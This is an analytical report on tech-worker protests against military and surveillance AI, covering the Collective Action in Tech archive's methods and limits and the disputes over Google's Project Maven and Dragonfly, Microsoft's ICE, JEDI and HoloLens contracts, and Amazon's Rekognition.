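# Worker protests over military and surveillance AI in the Collective Action in Tech archive

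## What the archive records and what its numbers show

Since 2018, employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and some smaller technology companies have protested their employers' work for armies, police forces and immigration agencies. They have signed letters, refused assignments and staged sit-ins, and some have lost their jobs. The disputes mostly concern artificial intelligence, such as software that analyzes drone footage or recognizes faces, and the cloud computing (rented storage and processing power) it runs on.

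Collective Action in Tech (CAIT), a volunteer project, keeps a public archive of collective actions of every kind from across the tech industry, including many of the protests over military and surveillance AI. A collective action is a step that workers take together to press an employer or the public, such as a letter, a walkout, a refusal to work or a union drive. Far more of the archive concerns pay and working conditions than weapons or surveillance. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) called the archive the most comprehensive documentation of such actions they knew of. Most attempts to count tech protests start from it.

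The last openly readable copy of the archive is a list on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It holds 506 dated records, the newest from 29 April 2022. Information about later events, including most of the protests over Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, has to come from other reporting.

### Who keeps it

JS Tan, a former tech worker, and Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya, a sociologist, are the people academics should cite for the data. On the GitHub page, Tan and Nedzhvetskaya (2020) write in *Collective Action in Tech* that the archive is meant to provide data on organizing, find connections between different efforts and help "to build worker power in tech". Other maintainers on an earlier Collective Action in Tech staff list included Clarissa Redwine, who had helped organize the union at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, and Ben Tarnoff, a tech worker who cofounded *Logic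 Magazine*. Collective Action in Tech's current *About* page is blunter and refers to building a "counter-power" to the tech and AI industry.

The people who decide what goes into the archive want the movement to grow. Organizers talk to them, so they hear about actions that a neutral archivist would miss, but they also have an incentive to include marginal cases. They have published at least one finding unfavorable to the movement, writing in a review of 2020 that there was little evidence that companies consistently meet the demands in open letters.

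### From news story to entry

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) describe their method in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*. They first searched NexisUni, a commercial database of news text, for stories about the computing and information technology industry. A story matched if one of eleven protest terms appeared within 25 words of one of four employment terms. The protest terms include "strike", "petition" and "boycott", but also loose ones like "letter" and "discuss". The employment terms are "employee", "worker", "contract" and "labor", with any ending.

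The keyword search finds some protests more easily than others. A story about employees petitioning against a Pentagon contract will match more than one keyword. "Refuse" and "resign" are not on the list, so a team that quietly declines an assignment will reach the archive only if the reporter uses one of the listed words or someone tells the archive's maintainers.

After the first search, the archive's keepers relied on a network of organizers, reporters who cover tech labor, and Google Alerts, which are automatic notices of new search results, to find more actions. Members of the public could also submit actions through a form, and about 5% of entries had come from these submissions as of 2021.

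The archive includes an action if it involves at least two employees who see themselves as a group with a shared cause, and if that cause matters to people who neither work at the company nor have money in it. The group must have tried to spread the cause beyond its own members, although an internal letter that only colleagues can read is enough. Management must not have started the action. A lawsuit counts if it has class-action status or leads to further collective action.

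The participants must also be "tech workers", or have been within the past year. The archive defines the term very broadly to cover anyone in the industry, whatever their job, and the industry includes online retailers and social media companies. Amazon warehouse staff, delivery riders and the contractors who screen posts for Facebook all count. So do academics who study technology, and students and interns who are preparing to enter the industry. This is why the archive includes student protests such as the one in June 2020, when more than 90 people and organizations connected with MIT asked its computing college to break ties with companies that sell to police departments and to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

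The rules cannot fix the archive's dependence on the press, especially the English-language press. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched only in English. Through 2020, 72% of the actions took place in the United States, Canada or online, and 58% at seven American companies: Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Lyft, Microsoft and Uber. They opened the archive to outside contributions partly to correct this, but the 5% that came from those contributions does little to correct it.

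Online discussion of the archive's actions is similarly skewed. *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action* (Anonymous and Chau, 2023) matched 477 of them to 58,984 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. It found that actions without blue-collar, contract or gig workers drew 4.5 times as many comments as those with them.

### Why 506 entries are not 506 events

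The snapshot lists some events twice. Two entries dated 3 February 2022 cover the formation of a union at Nava PBC, a company that builds software for government services. A third, in March, covers the employer's recognition of that union. Two entries from the first week of January 2022 describe a request by the same Google Fiber subcontractors for a union election.

The archive also undercounts. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list about 45 strikes by Chinese food delivery drivers over one year as a single action. An entry can therefore represent half of one union announcement or dozens of separate strikes.

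The keepers have not always followed their own rules on what to include either. They exclude video games and digital media as neighboring industries, yet the snapshot includes a union at the game company Activision Blizzard in January 2022 and a planned walkout there in April. It also includes staff at the broadcaster NPR. An entry from May 2020 concerns two women, one at Amazon and one at Whole Foods, who each kept a tally of coronavirus infections at work. They had never spoken to each other, which seems to conflict with the rule about a group united by a shared cause.

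The archive is still useful, but these limitations mean that a difference of five or ten entries between two years or two companies is too small to support an argument.

A bigger gap is outcomes, because the public list has columns for a date, a description and a link, but none for results. When the keepers knew how something ended, they sometimes added it to the description. One entry on the meal-kit company HelloFresh has a later note that workers at one site voted 166 to 91 against a union. An edit to the entry for Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract, raises the number of supporters from about 390 to 2,000 but gives no result. The entry for the June 2020 letter in which more than 1,650 Google employees asked the company to stop selling technology to police has no update, so a reader cannot tell whether Google refused, whether it made some concession, or whether nobody went back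 to check.

When a description does include a result, its wording can imply a causal link that no one has established. In January 2021, according to the archive, Amazon suspended hosting for the social network Parler "after" employees sent internal messages and joined a petition. That order is correct, but Amazon also acted three days after the storming of the US Capitol, which the same entry links to Parler. The archive alone doesn't show how much each influenced Amazon's decision.

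Boag and colleagues add that the entries describe individual actions rather than campaigns, which are series of actions with one goal, such as ending a particular contract. An entry written in the week of a letter cannot include a concession made two years later or its subsequent reversal.

The archive's GitHub page now opens with a notice that its maintainers have deprecated this copy and moved the data to "a different system", with a link to the project's website. The page gives its last update as 18 March 2023, but its newest entry is from April 2022, so in practice the public record of actions ends there. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022), a listing in an outside directory of such projects, gives the same total of 506 and is now labeled "put to rest". CAIT itself is still active as an organizing and publishing group.

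### The yearly totals

The archive's keepers published their totals for 2019 and 2020 in a review titled *2020*, on the website of Progressive International, a left-wing network that CAIT had just joined. They counted 114 actions in 2019 and 119 in 2020, which they called a record year "by a slim margin". They warned that they could count only actions the press had reported. Growth might have leveled off, or reporters busy with the pandemic might have missed more actions.

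In a 2020 appeal for contributions, Collective Action in Tech said that actions had tripled each year from 2017 through 2019. If the 2019 figure is 114, there were about 40 actions in 2018 and about a dozen in 2017. Some of this growth is surely real, since the big Google protests happened in these years. But the same appeal described the documenting work as little more than a year old, so the archive's keepers would have had to reconstruct 2017 from old news stories. They could follow 2020 as it happened, using alerts and messages from organizers, which usually catches more actions.

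The total stays roughly flat after 2020, and the snapshot has about 110 entries for 2021. In their 2020 review, the archive's keepers reported that white-collar actions had dropped significantly while actions by gig, contract and blue-collar workers kept growing. Amazon workers alone held more actions that year than workers at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple combined, and three quarters of the Amazon actions were about Covid-19.

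A separate count shows a similar pattern for office staff. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) searched US newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft workers up to March 2025 and identified 153 actions from an initial 11,859 articles. Reported activity at the two companies peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Unlike the archive, his count includes things people do alone, such as quitting or leaking a document. He cannot say whether workers protested less or editors lost interest, and he names the second possibility as a limitation he could not correct for. Because both sources rely on newspapers, their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

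Nedzhvetskaya and Tan looked for every action from 2010 to 2020 that directly involved AI and found 25 among more than 300. Ten of the 25 protested specific corporate contracts. By this report's count, eleven of the 25 concern weapons, the military, policing or immigration enforcement. Google and Microsoft employees took eight of those eleven actions, four at each company. Outside researchers took the other three, including a call by 50 academics to boycott a South Korean university over suspected work on AI weapons.

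The two founders also sorted the actions by the kind of claim the workers made. Some workers say that a system harms them personally, as Uber drivers did when they sued over automated firings. Others say that they know the system from the inside and can see its dangers. Still others say that they should have a say in how the products of their labor are used. Workers relied on this last claim in seven of the eight employee protests. The exception is a June 2020 email in which Microsoft employees asked the company to drop the Seattle police as a customer. Many of them had been at the Black Lives Matter protests and had seen or suffered the police response.

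The list of 25 is incomplete, even by its own standard. It omits the June 2018 letter in which Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, which Boag and colleagues describe. It also deliberately excludes contract disputes that are not centered on AI, such as the one at the social media firm Hootsuite over its ICE contract. The founders date one Microsoft letter, which opposed a Pentagon cloud contract, to October 2018 in one place and March 2019 in another.

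Even fewer of the 2021 entries, about four of roughly 110, deal with military or immigration work: two letters by tech employees over ties to Israel's military and government, an appeal by German computer scientists against armed drones, and a lawsuit by former Google employees who had opposed a possible immigration contract. Abdalla found a larger share at Google and Microsoft, where anti-war and pro-Palestinian actions made up 22 of 153. His count runs three years longer and includes the protests after the Gaza war began in 2023.

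### What the ethics tag picks out

The full records include labels that the plain GitHub list omits. Some labels give the type of worker, and the ethics tag marks actions about the social effects of a company's products or conduct. Boag and colleagues based their study on the ethics tag.

They took the 139 entries through 2021 that had the tag and sorted them with a scheme from Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance. His 1973 book lists 198 methods, from mock funerals to general noncooperation with a government. If an entry described two actions, such as a letter and a walkout, they counted both, which brought the total to 150 actions. At least one author coded each action, and the group discussed the doubtful ones.

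Letters and petitions made up 73 of the 150. Assemblies of protest or support followed with 13, then protest strikes with 11 and what Sharp calls alternative social institutions, mostly unions, with 9. The rest were spread across other methods, and most of Sharp's 198 methods did not occur. The paper found no strike by a majority of a company's workforce.

Different coders might change the small categories slightly, but letters would remain the largest category under almost any recoding. How far this lead reflects the protests themselves is less certain. A letter has a text, a date and a number of signatures, which makes it easy to report, and it is easy to find with a search whose terms include "letter", "open letter" and "petition". A slowdown on a disliked project has no such details, so it is harder for journalists to report.

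The tag appears on 49.8% of entries for white-collar workers and 8.6% of those for blue-collar workers, and there are 1.7 white-collar entries for every blue-collar one. Part of the gap comes from how protests are labeled, so it doesn't show that engineers protest on principle and warehouse workers for money. A programmer's objection to a drone contract fits the tag because the harm falls on strangers, while a warehouse worker's walkout over an unsafe building in a pandemic looks like a labor dispute because the harm falls on her and her colleagues. The line between the two is not firm, and the 139 entries include the new union at the publishing platform Medium and a memorial for a delivery rider killed at work, where his colleagues demanded employee status and $20 an hour.

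### From social protest to labor organizing

White-collar workers often begin with protests over ethics, and *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025), published in the labor relations journal *ILR Review*, examines what they do afterwards. It covers only professionals, such as software engineers, product managers and designers. It separates social activism, which is workplace protest about a company's effect on society, from labor activism over pay, job security, conditions or union recognition. Tan and Emily Mazo both maintain CAIT, which lists the journal as one of four academic publications that have used the archive as a primary source.

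In their data, periods of intense social activism came before periods of heightened labor activism. A regression, which estimates how one thing varies with another, supported this sequence. Labor activism became more likely at a company six months to a year after its workers had engaged in social activism.

Their explanation begins with professional pride. Engineers want their work to do some good, so they object when they think it does harm. People who sign a letter or plan a walkout together come to trust one another, and the sociologist Rick Fantasia calls what grows out of such conflicts "cultures of solidarity". When management resists or retaliates, employees who had thought of themselves as partners in the company realize that they are subordinates. On this account, workers who have protested a contract together are then ready to organize over their own working conditions.

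The timing makes the reverse explanation, that union drives produce the ethical protests, less likely to be the full explanation, but it does not establish that the protests cause union drives. A few experienced organizers in one office could be behind both, or a harsh new executive could provoke first a protest letter and later a union drive. Comparing a company with itself over time controls for fixed traits, such as its location or founding culture, but not for changes like these. A list of dated events also doesn't record trust or disillusionment, so identifying the mechanism requires other evidence, such as interviews.

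Because the data come from press reports, labor activism could appear to follow social activism even if only the coverage had changed. After a famous protest at a company, reporters cultivate sources there and the archive's keepers watch it more closely. A small pay dispute that would have gone unnoticed a year earlier is then reported and added to the archive.

Individual entries partly support this argument. When the Alphabet Workers Union went public at Google in January 2021, its organizers credited a decade of earlier actions at the company. But conflict with management can also end with workers leaving. Employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase held a virtual walkout in June 2020 after the chief executive would not commit the company to publicly supporting Black Lives Matter. That autumn he said that activism had no place at work and offered severance pay to those who disagreed.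 More than 60 people, about 5% of the staff, accepted and left.

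## Google in 2018: Project Maven and Dragonfly

When Google's employees began objecting to military work, they had a recent example to draw on in the Never Again pledge. Leigh Honeywell, a security manager at the messaging company Slack, and several co-organizers wrote it in December 2016, a month after Donald Trump won the presidency. Trump had said during his campaign that he would "certainly implement" a database of Muslims. Software Ethics Casebook's *Never Again pledge* reproduces the text, in which the signers refused "to build a database of people based on their Constitutionally-protected religious beliefs" or to help with mass deportations. About 60 people signed on the first day according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, and more than 100 according to Fortune (2016). The total eventually reached 2,843.

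Boag and colleagues treat the pledge as a success. Before the pledge, Twitter was the only large technology firm that had publicly opposed a registry. Afterward, Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others made similar commitments, and the administration did not pursue the idea. But there was no known registry contract to turn down, so the companies gave up little by making these promises. Project Maven was a harder test because Google had already signed the contract.

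### A small contract or a pilot

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that began in April 2017, initially to find objects in drone video. People label vehicles, buildings and other objects in a large set of images. A machine-learning model trains on the labeled images until it can pick out similar objects in new footage and flag them for a human analyst. Google joined the project in September 2017, and by December the project had 150,000 labeled images.

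Google described its part as minor. According to Fortune (2018), the company said that the contract was only a test on unclassified images, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". The officers who ran Maven similarly said that the software helped people decide and was not a weapon that picked its own targets. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who founded the project, also saw a strategic reason for it because he was worried about China's advances in military AI.

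Critics thought human review did not resolve their objections to the project. Peter Asaro, one of three scholars who wrote an academic letter against it, described its aim as improving drones' ability to identify humans. Finding a person on video can be an early step in killing that person, whoever makes the final decision.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the contract was worth. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that it was worth $9 million. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) cited reports that Google expected $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million. Greene conceded part of this on 8 June, a week after the company had decided to leave the project. "I did not always have accurate information," she wrote to staff, adding that the contract "actually was a different number". She had not corrected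 herself earlier because she expected the correction to leak. Some later accounts, including the one by Boag and colleagues, still give the $9 million figure.

### The petition

The fullest inside account is Ben Tarnoff's interview with an organizer who used the pseudonym Kim, published on the Collective Action in Tech website. Kim was partisan and is the only source for some of the details below.

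A group of employees from several teams first raised their objections with Greene and the human resources and ethics compliance staff, who dismissed the objections. Early in 2018 the group posted about Maven on Google's internal social network. Most people outside the cloud unit had not heard of the contract until then. The response was strong enough that the group helped write an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

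Global News printed the letter, which opens, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers asked Pichai to cancel Project Maven and to commit publicly that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war.

About a hundred people signed on the first night, and the number passed a thousand within a day. At a company-wide meeting, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice employees had apart from the question period. Kim recalled that cofounder Sergey Brin replied that letting her ask the question was her voice, and that very few companies would allow it. Kim thought he was right about other companies, but his answer brought in another five or six hundred signatures that day.

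Management responded with more meetings. Boag and colleagues describe a town hall in April at which executives and some of the employees who wrote the petition debated the contract in front of staff. Kim recalled three two-hour sessions, one each for the American, European and Asian offices, all open to anyone in the company. Executives told staff that they were drafting ethical principles for military work but could not stop the business in the meantime. Employees also posted many jokes about Maven on the internal meme site, and Kim said executives began to use the memes to gauge discontent.

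Sources differ on how many people took part. Asaro gives more than 3,100 signatures in May, Bloomberg more than 4,000 in June, and the archive "nearly five thousand". The petition was still collecting names, which may explain much of the difference. Bloomberg put its figure at roughly 5% of full-time staff.

The resignation counts are harder to reconcile. Asaro, citing press reports, gives more than a dozen, and The Next Web, looking back in 2026, reported at least 12. The archive gives "dozens", but its entry shares its wording with the introduction to Kim's interview, so the higher figure comes from the movement's side and does not appear to be a separate count. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had joined Google in 2011, was among those who resigned. He complained of poor communication about the contract and said that managers had once listened to employees who thought a decision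 was wrong.

### The Group of Nine

Early in 2018 a much smaller group, several influential engineers in the cloud division, put pressure on Google by refusing to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from others on the network. Colleagues called them the Group of Nine. Google needed the air gap to compete for sensitive government work. Amazon and Microsoft already had the certificates to hold sensitive government data, and Google did not. Without an air gap it might struggle to win parts of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth about $10 billion.

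After hearing the engineers' objections, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone the feature, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Another source said only that the engineers had reduced its scope. Bloomberg noted that the feature was not technically very difficult and that Google could easily have found others to build it. The engineers' leverage therefore came less from rare skills than from their standing with colleagues. The current and former employees who spoke to Bloomberg called the refusal a catalyst for the larger protests.

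The archive has separate entries for the petition and the refusal, and their dates give a misleading sequence. In the copy of the public snapshot on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the Maven entry is dated 30 May 2018 and the Group of Nine entry 21 June. The second date is when Bloomberg published its story, months after the refusal. Someone who sorted the entries by date would conclude that the engineers acted after Google had given way. The fuller record at Collective Action in Tech lists nine workers and tags the action "Military Contracts", but it has the same date. It also includes only the source who said that Hölzle postponed the feature.

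### What the workers asked for and what they got

On 1 June 2018 Greene told cloud staff at a meeting that Google would not seek another Maven contract after the current one expired. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* quotes the original report by the technology site Gizmodo, which was based on three people familiar with the announcement. Greene said Google would not choose the project today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. She added that Google had taken the contract when it was actively seeking military work, which Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) also reported.

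This is unusually direct evidence that a protest worked, because Greene, the executive in charge of the contract, gave the backlash against it as a reason. "Backlash" could include bad press and academic criticism as well as the petition, but employees had prompted most of that press and criticism. Greene's remark doesn't separate the petition's effect from that of the Group of Nine or the resignations.

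The workers had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google let it run. A wire story, *Reports* (2018), said the 18-month deal would end in late 2019, but 18 months starting in September 2017 would end in March 2019, the date Kim gave. Kim wanted Google to stop at once, admit a mistake and thank its employees.

Google answered the second demand, a promise never to build technology for war, with a narrower promise. On 7 June it published its AI Principles, drawn up with advice from its leading AI researchers. It said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to injure them. It also ruled out some kinds of surveillance and anything "likely to cause overall harm". Kelleher (2018) summed up skeptics' reaction in the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial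 Intelligence*.

The weapons clause still allowed a great deal of military business. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) assured customers the same day that the company would keep working with government organizations on cybersecurity, productivity tools and healthcare, and would still support the military within the guidelines. Google also kept pursuing other Defense Department cloud contracts.

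It isn't clear that the clause would have ruled out Maven. Google could have signed the same contract again if the software's principal purpose was to save analysts' time, as the company maintained, but not if it was to find targets. Employees and executives had argued over this question for months, and under the new wording Google's management would decide it. The company removed the weapons pledge in 2025.

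### Maven after Google

Defenders of the contract had a practical argument as well as a patriotic one. Kim recalled often hearing, "If we don't build it, someone else will." They were right, as Palantir, a data-analysis company with close ties to the military and intelligence agencies, reportedly took over Google's part of the work by 2019. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the company had won a five-year contract that year to bring its Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands. American forces had used Maven in February 2024 to narrow down targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria.

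By then Maven did far more than label drone video. It combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other data on one screen, suggests targets and passes human decisions on to weapons systems. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. The growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Pentagon had raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 its deputy secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defense budget.

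Maven's expansion has continued this autumn. The Marine Corps widened its access to the system on 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). At the end of November, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that Poland had also signed a contract for it.

Stanley's case for Maven is that AI helps commanders make better decisions faster. The number of strikes is evidence of speed, but judging whether the decisions were better would require knowing how many targets were correctly identified and who else died.

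Maven's later use bears out the protesters' fear that a modest pilot would lead to something bigger. Officers at the time described Maven as a pilot for the whole department. The later use does not prove that Google misdescribed its work in 2018, because the system Palantir sells is much larger than the one Google worked on.

It is unknown whether Google's exit slowed Maven at all. The petitioners had asked only that Google stay out of the program, not that it end. To the argument that another company would simply take the work, Kim replied that a refusal at one company encourages workers elsewhere to refuse. Palantir's willingness to take the work doesn't refute that claim, which is about other companies' employees.

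### Dragonfly

In early August 2018, two months after Google published its AI Principles, the news site The Intercept revealed that the company was secretly developing a censored search engine for China called Dragonfly. Google had withdrawn its earlier censored search service from the country in 2010. Most employees learned of Dragonfly from the press.

About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter that month. Meyer (2018), in *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine*, quotes their complaint that they lacked the information "required to make ethically-informed decisions" about their work. In the full text, which Gizmodo published as *Here’s the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership*, the signers focused on how Google made decisions about projects like Dragonfly. They did not demand that Google cancel Dragonfly, and said they were discussing its morality elsewhere. They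 wanted an ethics review structure that included rank-and-file employees, ombudspeople whom staff would help choose, and enough openness for employees to decide what they were willing to work on.

They also asked the company to publish ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and the air-gap project under the AI Principles. Two months after the Principles came out, then, employees did not know how Google would apply them to Maven, the contract that had prompted them. "The Principles alone are not enough," they wrote. BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company's Secret, Censored Search Engine* described the letter as part of a wider effort in which separate groups of organizers at Google were starting to work together.

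Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist, resigned over Dragonfly at the end of August 2018 and took his objections to the US Senate the following month. The archive has no entry for his resignation, which is consistent with its rule that an action must involve at least two employees. It also has no entry for the August letter, which 1,400 people signed and national newspapers covered. This is a serious omission for anyone counting its Google entries.

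The archive does have the next letter, *We are Google employees. Google must drop Dragonfly* (2018). The archive's entry for 27 November 2018 describes Dragonfly as a search engine that would let the Chinese government block some results and spy on its users. This time the employees demanded cancellation, joining the human rights group Amnesty International in its call to end the project. They objected that Chinese law would require Google to give the government ready access to user data, which would make the company complicit in repression. They said their opposition was "not about China", since they objected to any technology that helped the powerful oppress the vulnerable.

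Ten employees signed the letter at first, and Gizmodo counted 407 signers a day later. Far fewer people signed than in August, but these signers published their names and job titles. They included Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, and at least one engineering director. Their willingness to criticize their employer by name may show as much conviction as a larger number of signatures on an internal letter.

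Google said publicly that the work was "exploratory" and that it was not close to launching a search product in China. Pichai had also said the company's experiments showed it could "serve well over 99 percent" of queries there, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Employees urge Google to drop Chinese 'Dragonfly' project over human rights concerns* (2018). On 11 December he told a House committee that Google had no plans to launch search in China at that time. He did not say the project was over, and some employees evidently did not believe it was. The archive records that about 100 Google employees and community activists rallied at the June 2019 shareholder meeting over sexual harassment and the plans for China. The following month Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate hearing that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

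It is harder to credit the workers for this than for the end of the Maven contract. Politicians from both parties had attacked Dragonfly, and Vice President Mike Pence had publicly called on Google to drop it. Human rights groups had been writing to the company since August. In Citizen Lab's *Open Letter*, sent on the day of Pichai's testimony, they backed the employees and complained that Google's October reply had not addressed their concerns.

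The most specific account of what stopped Dragonfly comes from The Intercept, which reported in December 2018 that the project's team had been studying searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to work out which results it would need to censor. Google's privacy staff had not known about this and confronted the managers responsible. The team then lost access to the data, and the project stalled. If that account is right, the decisive objection came from employees doing their assigned jobs, which the archive would not count as collective action. But they could object only because they had found out about the data, and the leaks and letters had made Dragonfly much harder to keep secret inside the company.

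## Microsoft, Amazon and the immigration contracts, 2018 to 2021

Within four weeks of Google's decision to leave Project Maven, employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce had written their own protest letters. Most of these employees were angry about immigration enforcement. The Trump administration was separating children from their parents at the Mexican border, and all three companies sold technology to ICE, to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), or to firms that worked with those agencies.

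### Microsoft and ICE

In a January 2018 blog post, Microsoft said it was proud to support ICE through its cloud service, Azure, and that Azure could help the agency "accelerate facial recognition and identification". The blog post resurfaced in June, and on 19 June employees posted an open letter to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, on an internal message board.

Gizmodo printed the employees' letter in *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract*. The signers asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, which they valued at $19.4 million, to adopt a public policy against working with clients who violate international human rights law, and to open its government contracts to review. Bach (2018) reported more than 100 signers in *CEO Satya Nadella Says He’s Against Family Separation*, while the archive lists "hundreds".

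Management replied the same day. Jason Zander, an Azure vice president, told staff that ICE was only moving mail, calendars, messaging and documents to the cloud, and that Microsoft was doing no AI or facial recognition work for the agency. In a memo that Axios' *Under fire, Microsoft CEO calls child separation policy "abhorrent"* (2018) reprints in full, Nadella called the separations "cruel and abusive", described the ICE work in the same terms as Zander, and did not offer to end it.

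Zander's description and the January post can both be accurate if the post listed what Azure could do and Zander listed what ICE was using. Employees had no way to check, which is why they had asked for contract reviews.

They tried again on 26 July. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya record in the archive that two employees presented Nadella with a petition of more than 300,000 signatures at a company gathering. Nearly all the signatures came from the public, and only 500 came from Microsoft employees, a figure that Jezebel's *Microsoft Workers Reportedly Confront CEO With Petition Demanding Termination of ICE Contract* also gives. The company had more than 130,000 staff.

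The number may be low partly because Microsoft's employees had trouble finding one another. JS Tan, who started the archive in 2018, was organizing at Microsoft at the time. In *The Beginnings of TWC*, Tan and Redwine recall that the company was so large and compartmentalized that it had few internal channels for political discussion. Tan first met like-minded coworkers on an outside chat server run by the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of organizers. Google's staff, by contrast, had argued about Maven on a company-wide social network.

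Microsoft kept the contract, and ICE now uses its cloud far more. Singh (2026) relayed a Guardian report, based on leaked documents, that ICE had more than tripled the data it stored in Azure in the six months to January 2026. Windows Central reports that the total rose from 400 to almost 1,400 terabytes, and notes that the documents do not list what kinds of information ICE stores there. Microsoft's response had barely changed since 2018. It said it supplied productivity and collaboration tools and did not think ICE was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

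### JEDI and the Army headset

The next two Microsoft letters were about military work. The Pentagon planned to award JEDI, its $10 billion cloud contract, to a single company. Google dropped out of the bidding on 8 October 2018, four days before the deadline. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have.

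The Google protesters can take some credit for the company's decision not to bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud computing contract. The AI Principles came out of the Maven dispute, and the Group of Nine had delayed a feature that Google needed for sensitive government work. But Google also said it would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had split the contract among several vendors, so it had not ruled out military cloud computing.

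On the day bids were due, people who identified themselves only as Microsoft employees published an open letter asking the company not to bid. They objected to the military uses of AI that the contract might support, and did not say how many people had signed. Microsoft bid anyway. Two weeks later its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would keep supplying the armed forces and that employees who objected could ask to move to other work. Moving would spare engineers from working on projects they thought wrong, but it would not give them what the letter writers wanted, a say in whether Microsoft did the work.

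Microsoft won the JEDI contract in October 2019, and Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos, had tainted the decision. In February 2020 a judge ordered Microsoft to stop work. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, saying that its needs had changed and the contract no longer met them. The lawsuit had also blocked the project for well over a year, and officials had warned Congress that the litigation might end it. The employees' letter played no visible part in the cancellation. In December 2022 the Pentagon split a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

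In November 2018 Microsoft won a $479 million Army contract to adapt HoloLens, its augmented-reality goggles, for soldiers. The Army called the device the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS. It projects maps, targets and night vision onto the wearer's view, and one of the Army's stated aims was to "increase lethality".

In February 2019 Microsoft employees circulated a letter demanding an end to the contract. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," they wrote, "and we demand a say in how our work is used." Some of them had helped build HoloLens for architects, surgeons and gamers, and they felt that Microsoft had changed the product's purpose without telling them. Several dozen people signed at first, and later more than a hundred. Nadella answered within days that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

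Two years later the Army agreed to buy up to $21.9 billion worth of the headsets over ten years, more than forty times the value of the contract in the letter. But soldiers who tested the IVAS headset reported headaches, nausea and eyestrain, and Congress cut most of the money for new units while Microsoft redesigned it. In 2025 Microsoft handed the program to Anduril, a weapons company founded by Palmer Luckey, the creator of the Oculus virtual-reality headset, and stayed on as the cloud provider. Microsoft's employees no longer build the device, but the handover came six years after their letter, and the Army's technical complaints are enough to explain it.

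### Rekognition

The dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, is the only one from these years in which a large company eventually did much of what its employees had asked. Rekognition compares a face in one image with a collection of stored faces and returns likely matches, each with a confidence score. A police department can use it to check a suspect's photograph against its mugshots.

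In May 2018, the ACLU and a coalition of other organizations called on Amazon to stop letting governments use Rekognition. The following month, Amazon employees cited the ACLU's findings in a letter asking Bezos to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement and to remove Palantir, which supplied software to ICE, from Amazon's cloud. Boag and colleagues put the number of signers at 500.

Amazon kept selling to the police. Bezos did not answer the letter publicly, but that October he said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. In July 2019, employees raised the issue of Palantir again in an email to internal mailing lists that accused the company of violating the terms of service of Amazon's cloud, but Amazon kept Palantir as a customer.

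Meanwhile, researchers were gathering technical evidence against Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis software. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found in February 2018 that commercial face-analysis systems did worse on women and on people with darker skin, though they had not tested Amazon's. In July the ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. A follow-up to the Buolamwini and Gebru study reported in January 2019 that Rekognition misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women about 31% of the time. Amazon disputed both tests, saying that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for police work and that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face.

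Little changed until a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 and millions of people joined protests. On 8 June IBM said it was leaving the facial recognition business. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft made a similar promise the next day. Amazon said it hoped Congress would pass rules during that year. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely.

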